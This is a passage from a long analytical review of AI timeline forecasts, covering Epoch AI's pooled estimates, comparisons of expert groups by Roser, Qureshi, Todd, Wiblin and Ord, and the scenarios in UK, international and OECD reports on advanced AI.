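| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 | 0.12 |
| **Weighted geometric mean of odds** | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 | |

Here the staff estimated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI then converted every probability *P* into odds, *O* = *P*/(1 − *P*), and averaged the logarithms of the odds:

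log *O*(*t*) = *w*₁ log *O*₁(*t*) + *w*₂ log *O*₂(*t*) + … + *w*₅ log *O*₅(*t*)

The combined probability is *O*/(1 + *O*). Epoch AI changed the formula because these forecasts are people's all-things-considered views, so the aim is to pool their information rather than to choose between their assumptions. It regards the geometric mean of odds as good practice for such pooling. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, this method was slightly more accurate than averaging the probabilities, although giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than the choice of formula.

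*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the plain average. It considers a case where one expert gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and you don't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If you believe exactly one expert is right, 5.5% is correct. If each has seen part of the evidence, the lower figure may be better, because the expert who says 1% may know something the other doesn't.

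For 2050, the five probabilities correspond to odds of 0.67, 1.70, 1.50, 1.50 and 0.79. The weighted average of their natural logarithms is 0.29, which converts to odds of 1.34 and a probability of 57%, the figure Epoch AI reports. The plain weighted average of the probabilities is also 57%, because the forecasts are close together. The choice of weights also matters little, since applying each staff member's weights separately gives between 54% and 59%.

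The figures for 2100 are less solid because several of them depend heavily on the gamma curves. Cotra did not give a probability for 2100, and the 97% comes from extending a curve fitted to her forecasts for earlier dates. It contradicts her statement that if TAI did not arrive fairly soon, most of the reasoning behind her forecast would have been wrong, and her probability would climb "very slowly" to 75%.

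Samotsvety's figures changed as well. Atkinson, one of the review's three authors, fitted a gamma curve to each of the eight forecasts and then pooled the curves. That gave an 89% chance of AGI by 2100, but pooling the forecasters' own answers with the same formula gives 82%. Two of the eight thought AGI might never arrive, because a catastrophe could prevent it. A gamma curve cannot represent this, since it always rises towards 100%. The fitted curves also put the 10% date at 2024, earlier than any of the eight forecasters did.

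The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to probabilities near 0% or 100%, so these distortions affect the average. Using 82% for Samotsvety and, say, 80% for Cotra lowers the average of the judgment-based forecasts for 2100 from 88% to about 80%.

In Karnofsky's row, Epoch AI at first treated "more than 10%" by 2036 as exactly 10%. A reader pointed out that this would make the curve too low, and suggested leaving that figure out of the fit and checking afterwards that the curve was above 10% in 2036. Epoch AI did so, and the new curve gives about 31% by 2036, which is probably too high. Karnofsky expected a 50% chance by 2060 and only about two thirds by 2100, and a gamma curve that rises so slowly after 2060 has to rise steeply at the start. The new curve reaches 10% in 2024, about a year after the review appeared, although Karnofsky had said he was especially sceptical of TAI by 2036.

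### Why there is no combined date

Vasco Grilo, who had earlier examined Karnofsky's timelines with Holm, noted in the forum discussion that the average of the two medians, 2089 and 2045, is 2067. He asked how much weight each kind of forecast should get. Sevilla answered other questions in the discussion but did not answer this one.

In its review, Epoch AI regards the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgments as roughly "posterior-forming". A model helps someone form an initial view, and a judgment is the view they reach after considering everything, including the models. Averaging the two would be like averaging a doctor's diagnosis with a test result the doctor had already used. Competent judgments therefore replace the models, and it is unclear why incompetent ones should get any weight.

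On this reading, the gap between the averages shows how much evidence the forecasters must think they have beyond what is in the models. Going from the models' 27% chance by 2050 to the forecasters' 57% multiplies the odds by about 3.6. Epoch AI infers that the forecasters relied on a lot of information or reasoning that none of the models contain. It couldn't tell whether they rejected the models' methods or accepted them with different inputs, but it thought that most had taken an inside view based on recent progress in machine learning.

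That seems right for the near term but less necessary for later dates. Biological anchors alone gives a 47% chance of TAI by 2050 and 78% by 2100, each about ten percentage points below the forecasters' judgments. For those dates, most of the gap between the judgments and the weighted averages disappears if the forecasters ignored the outside-view models. But biological anchors gives only 8% by 2030, while the forecasters gave 25% in late 2022 and early 2023. The models don't explain that higher figure, so the case for it rests on the forecasters' own reading of recent progress.

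For 2030 and 2050, a planner choosing between the two averages has good reason to prefer the one based on judgments, because it depends much less on the weights. The forecasters' agreement is weaker support than it looks, since they had read much of the same work. Neither average is much use for 2100, because the model-based figure depends on whom one asks at Epoch AI and the judgment-based figure depends partly on the shape of a curve.

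### The review after January 2023

Epoch AI said it hoped to revisit the review as new models and forecasts appeared. Apart from adding new Samotsvety figures and correcting Karnofsky's, it does not seem to have done so. In August 2026, the review still used the Metaculus forecast from October 2022. The review came with a tool that let readers set their own weights, which meets Grilo and Holm's request better than any fixed set of weights could.

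Epoch AI later built its own models instead of repeating the review. One of these, GATE, estimates the computation needed for AGI the same way biological anchors does but also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, a page collecting its work on timelines, lists a July 2026 report on whether limits to running research in parallel could delay an explosion in AI progress even after AI automates the research.

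In a later podcast, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave a median of about 2055 to 2060 for when the US economy will start growing by more than 5% a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. That is later than the median of the review's judgment-based forecasts and earlier than the median of its model-based forecasts, though the review's forecasts were for different milestones.

The review's model-based average has held up less well than its method, because half of the weight is on assumptions Cotra made in 2020. One was that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual rate at 200%.

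## Reviews that compare groups of experts, 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI's eight staff members disagreed about how much weight to give each model, and the models' median shifted by decades depending on whose weights were used. Several later reviewers compare groups of forecasters side by side and list the faults of each, without computing an average. This suits readers who only want to know whether serious people expect AI soon. But the reviewers may still be weighting the groups implicitly, because they have to choose which groups to include and which faults to mention.

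### A chart of 1,128 people

Three weeks after Epoch AI's review, Roser (2023), in *AI timelines*, put the forecasts of 1,128 people into one chart for Our World in Data, a website that presents research on global problems. The group included 812 AI researchers from surveys of 2018, 2019 and 2022, 315 Metaculus forecasters, and Cotra. For the surveys, Roser plotted each researcher's own 50% date instead of a combined curve, so the chart shows how little the researchers agree, which a median conceals. In the 2022 survey, half the researchers gave a date before 2061 and 90% gave one within 100 years, while a few thought human-level AI would never arrive.

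Roser has reservations about all three sources. Researchers know the technology but may be poor at predicting it. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, but the brothers flew two years later. Metaculus forecasters get feedback on their accuracy, but the AI system in their question would change the world much less than the one Cotra had in mind. Cotra's range of plausible dates spans half a century. Roser concludes that there is no consensus, but most people who study the question see an even chance of transformative AI within 50 years.

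That second conclusion depends on a choice that he explains only in an appendix. The chart includes the AI Impacts survey's answers about high-level machine intelligence but leaves out those about the full automation of labor, which gave much later dates. This is equivalent to giving the automation question zero weight, and it removes the main evidence in these surveys for dates more than 50 years away.

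### Qureshi and the scaling assumption

Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2024 review for Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group, covers more sources and discusses their assumptions at greater length. Qureshi found that most recent median dates fell 10 to 40 years ahead. An automated summary of the review misstated this as a 10–50% chance within 10 to 40 years, which is a weaker claim. The 10–50% range fits a different finding in the review, that AI safety specialists usually gave transformative AI that chance of arriving within 15 years and a more than 50% chance within 40 years.

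Many of these forecasts rely on the scaling hypothesis, which holds that neural networks will become arbitrarily capable mainly through more computation. Cotra's model, for example, estimates the required computation from biology. In 2023 Epoch AI tried another method, the Direct Approach, based on how well language models imitate human writing.

Epoch AI based its forecast on how much text a judge would have to read to be 90% sure whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The better the model, the more the judge has to read. Researchers have measured how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training computation grows, and Epoch AI used these "scaling laws" to estimate how the required length grows too. Once the judge would need more text than a typical scientific paper contains, the model could write papers in the scientist's place. After allowing for human judges being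 slower than an ideal one, Epoch AI estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033, almost 20 years before Cotra's median.

Qureshi raised several objections. The scaling laws came from general internet text and might not hold for science. They also imply that an ideal judge could recognize text from the models of the time after a few words, which Epoch AI took as a sign that its extrapolation could be far off. Developers might run out of good training data, which would make the dates too early. Yudkowsky had argued that a new kind of algorithm might use computation in a completely different way from earlier ones. No smooth projection could capture that, so the dates would be too late.

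The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts more basic assumptions. She argues that success at a narrow task need not be a step towards general intelligence, and that the hardest tasks for machines may be ones people find easy, such as charades. Neither Mitchell nor Yann LeCun, another prominent sceptic, offered a date, so their views don't affect the 10-to-40-year range. Qureshi noticed that the first batch of individual forecasts leaned towards early dates, so added Robin Hanson, who expected human-level AI to take more than a century. But this approach could only add sceptics who give numbers. Quantitative models have a similar bias, since it is hard to build one without assuming that performance improves predictably.

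### Todd's five groups

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours compared the years by which five groups expected a 25% chance of AGI.

| Group | 25% chance by | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | See the next generation of systems first; most accurate about recent progress | Selection bias; reasons to exaggerate; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
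| AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | Understand the technology; less selection bias | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong; would probably give earlier dates by 2025 |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | Good at near-term forecasts; interested in AI | Probably drawn to the site's AI questions by enthusiasm; near-term skill may not carry over |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before the boom of 2023; near-term skill may not carry over |
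| Samotsvety, 2023 | about 2029 | Excellent record; know more about AI | Near-term skill may not carry over; more inclined to think AI important |

The date by which a forecaster gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving is a sensible measure. It matters more than the median date to someone deciding whether to prepare now, and it depends less on the probabilities assigned to distant years, which few forecasters think about carefully.

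The entries are harder to compare than they look. Todd says company leaders were predicting AGI in two to five years, or 2027 to 2030 counting from January 2025. He doesn't explain how he got from this to a 25% chance by 2026. He also says Samotsvety used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus, which includes skill with robots, but Samotsvety had asked whether a system could pass for human under hostile questioning.

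Todd concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, and that the experts can neither rule it in nor rule it out. He compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, which nobody would do just because the experts hadn't reached a consensus. But staying off an aeroplane is a small sacrifice, so the comparison, like Karnofsky's with the pandemic, supports precautions that require little sacrifice better than those that require a lot.

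### Are the faults hidden weights?

Todd writes, "I put some weight on all the groups," but he doesn't say how much weight each group gets. He says this weighting "averages me out" at the view that AGI before 2030 is realistic but that many experts expect it to take much longer.

They would matter if he wanted a date. The plain average of the five years is 2032. It falls to about 2028 or 2029 without the superforecasters, and rises to about 2034 without the company leaders. Averaging years is a crude way to combine forecasts, but it shows how much one group can change the result.

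The faults also suggest which way to adjust each group's dates. Company leaders, Metaculus users and Samotsvety may all be too enthusiastic about AI, which suggests moving their dates later. The researchers and superforecasters answered before much of the recent progress, which suggests moving theirs earlier. A reader who makes both corrections will reach a rough estimate near the middle, at about 2030, but Todd doesn't say how large the corrections should be. Someone who thinks enthusiasm is the worst fault will trust the researchers and superforecasters, while someone who worries more about old forecasts will trust the other three groups.

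Yet none of this affects Todd's stated conclusion that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion. That requires only one credible group to take the possibility seriously, and three of the five put the 25% date before 2030. He could delete both columns of strengths and weaknesses and still conclude the same thing. The weaknesses matter mainly to a reader trying to get a probability from the table, who has to decide how much weight to give each group.

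### Evidence in place of experts

Todd mostly preferred to rely on evidence about AI rather than experts' opinions. His colleague Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, reviewed that evidence twice in 2026.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had persuaded many people in early 2025 that AGI was close. By the end of the year, opinion had swung back. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded in January, gave several reasons:

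- Companies had trained these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. This works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. People had hoped the skills would carry over to messier tasks, such as organising an event, but mostly they didn't.
- More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but there weren't enough chips to go on to 10 or 100 minutes for everyday questions.
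- Reinforcement learning used computation very inefficiently. A model might reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated that it could be a millionth as efficient as the earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict text.
- Models still didn't learn on the job as a new employee does, and they changed most workplaces less than their demonstrations had suggested.
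- Automating programming might not speed up AI research much, because programming is only part of the work and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* had left out the second effect, and adding it moved their dates one to two years later.

Wiblin wasn't very confident in this reasoning, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns before and had found something else to scale up each time. He also rejected the more extreme view that progress had stopped, since an index combining many benchmarks had risen about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but he could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. He also saw a real chance that it would take much longer.

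In February, 80,000 Hours (2026) added a postscript to the written version, reporting that experts were already shortening their timelines again after Anthropic and OpenAI released much better coding agents. It also corrected two of the arguments. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of five to ten each year, so methods too expensive for everyday use could soon become affordable. Reinforcement learning had also given models new abilities, as well as making them more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do. Older models had almost never finished programming tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they reasoned, while newer ones could often finish tasks that take hours. 80,000 Hours still warned that opinion was probably shifting too far. Models might have become good enough to be worth using at work, which would feel like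 an acceleration even if progress was steady.

In the second review, Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, released in August, sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him. Five things made him expect AGI sooner:

- Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed.
- Revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic's had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May.
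- Anthropic reported that its model Claude now wrote 80% of the company's merged code and was speeding up its research.
- Claude Mythos, a very large new model, had brought about six months of progress in three.
- Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that as software tasks grew longer, the cost of having AI complete them stayed at about 3% of the cost of a human. This undid much of Wiblin's January argument about thinking time.

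The length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling every four months, as he had expected. He found it hard to interpret an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry.

Evidence that AI was still bad at messy real-world work made Wiblin expect AGI later. In Stockholm, the company Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a café. The system arranged for electricity and managed two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. After two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000, though Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people fail too. On a test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed only about 3% of tasks. These failures are close to what Mitchell had warned about, but Wiblin also saw clear improvement at such work.

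Overall, Wiblin's timelines shortened by about a year. He would now be shocked by fully automated AI research in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and finds it plausible in 2028.

Reviewing evidence has the advantage that readers can examine each item, and Wiblin examines much of it himself. For example, progress returned to its earlier rate after Mythos, so the jump may only show that Anthropic had trained a bigger model sooner than the trend implied. Anthropic also found that Mythos suggested a better research direction than its staff had taken in 64% of cases, but that figure covers only cases where the staff already thought they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, it was 20%.

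Counting five surprises against one doesn't measure how far a forecast should move. The agents, the revenue, the faster research and Mythos all partly reflect the success of one company's models, so counting them as four separate reasons exaggerates the case. Wiblin doesn't explain how he got from the list to one year. He also says, correctly, that how far the evidence should move someone depends on what that person expected beforehand. Readers can therefore learn from him which direction to revise their forecasts, but not what their final forecasts should be.

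Wiblin thinks people who say superintelligence might arrive in 2028 and people who expect it to take another 15 to 25 years still disagree mainly about four questions that the evidence hasn't settled. How many skills does AI need before it can improve itself without help? Can current methods teach abilities that are still mostly missing, such as learning from a few examples? Does training on tasks with checkable answers also improve performance on other tasks? Would a shortage of chips hold research back even after AI had replaced the researchers? On the last question, he thinks full automation might only double the rate of progress, or might multiply it by 10 or 20.

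### Ord's case for a broad distribution

The day before recording his second review, Wiblin interviewed Ord for the podcast. In the interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues that transformative AI is likely a decade away. He had set out his reasoning in March in *Broad Timelines* (2026), which urged people to spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than choose between short and long timelines.

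Ord starts by noting that well-informed people have disagreed for years. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume that almost all the others are wrong, although they are about as likely to be right. He adds that many of these people give wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of early dates, gave 2030 as his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but that date alone leaves out most of his uncertainty. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord read Kokotajlo's curve as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still.

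Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. His milestone is AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours.

He suggests that a mixture of three experts' forecasts, Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's, is a reasonable choice. A mixture is a linear average, the formula Epoch AI used for its models, and it gets wider when the experts disagree. With equal weights, its variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. Suppose three experts expect AI in 5, 10 and 20 years, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The mixture then has a standard deviation of 8 years.

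Ord therefore averages the experts' forecasts, which the other reviewers avoided doing. He weights the experts equally because he assumes they are equally likely to be right, and the lists of faults bear on that assumption. Equal weights give company leaders too little influence if they know things about the next generation of models that outsiders don't, and may give them too much if enthusiasm distorts their judgment. His conclusion doesn't depend on precise weights, because any mixture that gives serious weight to both early and late forecasters will cover a wide range of dates, but it does depend on the late forecasters deserving that weight.

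Kokotajlo has also changed his forecasts since the essay. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In its next update, the project moved its timelines slightly earlier again and was somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo's forecasts support Ord's case less as they put more probability on the next few years.

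People with broad distributions should also update them on new evidence. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose someone who agrees decides that the events of 2026 were twice as likely if transformative AI is that close as if it isn't. Their odds would double from 1:4 to 1:2, raising the probability from 20% to 33%, so they would still think it more likely than not that transformative AI is over five years away. It is therefore hard to say how far Ord and Wiblin disagree. Wiblin calls 2028 plausible without giving a probability, and he is talking about automated AI research, which could come well before Ord's milestone.

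Ord thinks a broad distribution is mainly useful for planning. He argues that uncertainty doesn't entitle a minister to pick whichever date is convenient, just as a mayor can't ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. But slow projects keep much of their value. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his figures it has a one in five chance of coming too late and keeps 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

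This understates the case for urgent work if effort matters more when AI arrives early. The world would be less prepared, so each person working on the problem could make a bigger difference. It would also be more like today's world, so it would be easier to plan for. A 20% chance of early arrival could then justify much more than 20% of the effort. Ord accepts part of this and wants governments to prepare much more for early arrival. He suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk have gone further and are betting on early arrival, but he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

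## Government and intergovernmental reports

Since 2023, governments have commissioned several reviews of what AI may soon be able to do, which draw on much of the same evidence as the private reviews. Two British papers from October 2023 quote dates for human-level AI. The larger international reports that followed mostly describe how experts disagree, or set out several possible futures without giving probabilities for them.

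### Two British papers

The UK government published two papers shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It came closest to giving a probability in one of them, *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper for the summit. *Frontier AI* reports that in some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a "greater than 10% chance" by 2035, and that forecasts from trends in computing costs and research inputs "sometimes" reach the same conclusion. It cites the 2016 and 2022 waves of ESPAI and the 2019 GovAI survey for the surveys, but only Karnofsky's 2021 overview for the forecasts.

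An official who has read only the discussion paper can't tell whether "greater than 10%" means 11% or 40%. The sources give more specific estimates for 2036: about 20% in the 2016 survey, 18% from Cotra's model and 8% from Davidson's priors. Davidson's figure is below 10%, which probably explains the word "sometimes".

The government then presents a second view, that "many, if not most, other researchers" don't expect AI to match people in general within twenty years. The two views are compatible. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast reached a 10% chance in 2029 and 50% only in 2060, so someone who shared that forecast would agree with both.

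Eight outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, commented on the paper. The government says the paper represents neither the experts' views nor government policy, so readers can't tell which parts the experts disputed.

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The paper cites surveys from 2011 to 2022 in which the estimated date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts whom the Office consulted gave dates for a first AGI that ran from "2025 to 2070 to never", and several people at leading AI laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The Office acknowledges in a note that these experts were not a representative sample.

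The Office cites the 2016 and 2022 waves of ESPAI but, like Roser, leaves out their much later dates for the full automation of labor, so the range it reports is narrower than the range in the surveys.

The Office gives several reasons for distrusting such figures. Surveys use different definitions and often have small or self-selected samples. Quantitative forecasts tend to rely on a narrow pool of experts and may leave out regulation, public acceptance and what people could achieve by combining several AI systems. Many of those who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and independent experts usually can't examine the systems.

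The Office also doubts that AGI is the right thing to forecast. The risks of a system depend on what it can do and how people use it. A system that was far better than people at hacking but poor at most other work would not count as AGI, but it would still be dangerous. This is a good reason not to give a date for AGI, but one could still give probabilities for when systems will have dangerous abilities.

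The Office's paper includes the "probability yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use to give phrases a numerical meaning. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" means 40–50%, and "almost certain" means 95–100%. The Office considers it almost certain that the leading models will become more capable over the next few years, as long as developers can get the data, computing power, money and skills, and highly likely (80–90%) that a few companies will build them. Few people would dispute either claim. The Office does not use the yardstick for the development of AGI, which readers most needed to see quantified. It says only that this is "not inevitable" and that experts are very uncertain.

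### A panel without a veto

The countries at Bletchley Park also agreed to support an international scientific report on AI safety, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. In a press release, the UK government said that the report's guiding principles were inspired by bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. However, governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which they do not do for this report.

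For the AI report, governments only nominate experts to an advisory panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists the first members, who came from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. They advise the chair and promote the findings at home. A separate group of independent writers has full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

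The panel's role is clearest in the first edition, an interim report of May 2024 to which 75 experts contributed. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explains that the panel saw a nearly final draft and that he and the secretariat tried to reach a consensus. Members who still disagreed could have their views printed at the end. Only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, did. He found the tone too negative and asked that later editions say more about human rights and AI's effects on society.

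No panel member recorded an objection to the passage on the pace of progress. This is weak evidence that they agreed on timelines, because the passage allows for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress, which hardly anyone could object to. The 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views in their contents. They attribute disagreements to "some experts" and "others", so a reader usually can't tell how many people hold each view or who they are.

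These reports probably give no date because they have no author whose opinion it could be. No government has a veto, so no single government could have kept a date out. Each edition says it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government, but a probability of AGI by 2035 is a degree of belief that someone has to hold. Epoch AI could publish an average in 2023 because its staff were willing to put their own weights on other people's forecasts. Bengio's contributors say that they "continue to disagree" on major and minor questions, and their task is to summarise the scientific literature. They could still have reported how far apart published forecasts are, as the Office did.

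### From three speeds to four scenarios

The international reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks, which is a much weaker concept than AGI. In the interim report, Bengio says that different experts think the capabilities of general-purpose AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely.

Researchers disagreed most about the scaling hypothesis, which Qureshi's review also examines. Some thought much more computing power, perhaps with modest new ideas, could lead to AI that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as people. Others thought AI would first need conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and unpredictable and might take many years.

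The interim report forecasts inputs to AI development. If trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computation as the largest models of 2023, and use it 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Multiplying the two gives an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times. The top of that range is nearly 17 times the bottom, even though the forecast looks less than three years ahead and covers something people can measure. The report also says that there is no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress, so a reader can't convert these figures into a date for transformative AI.

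The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) again said that further advances could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Its contributors, now 96 in all, finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced early results from its model o3, which did far better than earlier models on several hard tests. In a chair's note, Bengio alone then gave the report's clearest signal about the pace of progress, writing that it "may remain high or even accelerate". He admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach.

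The episode also showed that an annual report could be out of date on the day it was published. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) introduced the first of a series of shorter "Key Updates", because significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. The update reported that, since January, new training techniques had let AI systems reason step by step and work on their own for longer, which also made them harder to oversee. Frequent updates like this give forecasters a current starting point but don't replace a forecast.

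The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has much more on timing. Its more than 30 writers include Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Tom Davidson. The United States, where companies develop most of the leading models, is no longer listed among the countries that nominated panel members. AI companies were among the reviewers, though Bengio had kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest.

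Bengio and colleagues think progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically". They find "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. In their section on capabilities by 2030, they don't give a date for AGI. They rely on trends measured by Epoch AI and by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and on surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute.

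METR measures AI systems by how long a human professional would take to do the tasks they can complete. In 2025, AI agents could complete well-specified software tasks of about half an hour with 80% reliability, and this length had been doubling every seven months. If the trend continues, agents will complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 2030 figure depends on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. If the length was half an hour at the end of 2025, the trend reaches 64 hours, or eight working days, in early 2030 and about 24 working days by the end of the year. Bengio and colleagues warn that these tasks are tidier than real work and that many employers would need better than 80% reliability.

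Their projections of computing power are less careful. The key points at the start of the section give 125-fold growth by 2030 in the computation for the largest models, about 24 times less than the roughly 3,000-fold growth given in the main text. At the fivefold annual growth they quote, the first figure would take three years to reach and the second about five.

In a pilot study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI progress would speed up enough for six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, to happen in two. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long research projects, the forecasters raised their estimate to 18%.

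### How the scenarios work

Bengio and colleagues express their uncertainty mainly through four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed the scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, with input from Bengio and several of his co-writers.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could come about | Historical parallel |
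|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make mistakes and need a lot of help | Current methods reach their limits, or investment drops sharply | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can operate a computer but are poor at learning new skills | Further scaling brings smaller gains, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
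| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers overcome limits on learning | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though still mostly worse at physical ones | Algorithms improve dramatically, and AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

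Only the last scenario, in which AI matches people at cognitive work by 2030, comes close to AGI. A large official report now lists such a scenario as plausible, but "plausible" could mean a probability of 3% or 40%.

Scenarios can cover more than the speed of progress. The Government Office for Science based the scenarios in its 2023 paper on five uncertainties: what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. More than 30 experts helped it look for combinations that could plausibly occur together. In one of the five scenarios, open-source developers combine existing systems into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. In another, narrower systems put people out of work and provoke a public backlash.

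Officials can test a policy against each scenario. For example, a rule that applies only to a few large companies might work well in the second scenario but fail in the first, where governments struggle to hold open-source developers in other countries to account. Officials could not find this weakness from a single AGI date, because both scenarios are set in about the same years.

The Office left out scenarios in which things go mostly well because they would not test policies very hard, so the number of bad scenarios does not show how likely a bad outcome is. The UK government's June update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), again has five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". It groups them by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, much as the OECD does.

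### Planning without a probability

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. Readers could easily put too much trust in a forecast date that seemed to help with this dilemma. In ESPAI, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median forecast by about 70 years. If a report with a panel from 30 countries printed one of those medians, many readers would take it as settled science.

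Scenarios avoid this, and they are enough for some decisions. A government doesn't need probabilities to adopt a policy that works well in all four OECD scenarios. It can also prepare a costly measure in advance and wait for signs that it is needed. Bengio and colleagues suggest watching how AI performs on realistic tasks, how quickly algorithms improve and whether new kinds of ability appear. Waiting works only if the signs come early enough. If AI starts to speed up its own development, the time between the first clear sign and the consequences could be short.

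The IPCC offers a partial precedent for scenarios without probabilities. It doesn't assign probabilities to its greenhouse gas emissions scenarios, because emissions depend on choices that governments have yet to make. It does estimate how much warming each scenario would cause. The pace of AI also depends on policy, but the OECD's scenarios differ largely on technical questions, such as whether current methods are about to reach their limits. Experts can estimate probabilities for those, as they can for the climate's response to carbon dioxide.

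Readers who see four scenarios without probabilities may give each of them 25%, which would imply a one in four chance that AI matches people at cognitive work by 2030. Epoch AI's average of judgments from 2023 gives transformative AI the same probability by that year, but that figure comes from weighing forecasts.

A range that covers nearly every outcome is also hard to learn from, because events can rule out only its edges, as they have for the first OECD scenario, in which progress stalls after 2025. Readers can learn more from a specific projection, even when it is wrong. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but by August Wiblin put it at four months. Anyone who had planned around the seven-month figure now knows in which direction to revise the plan, and roughly how far.

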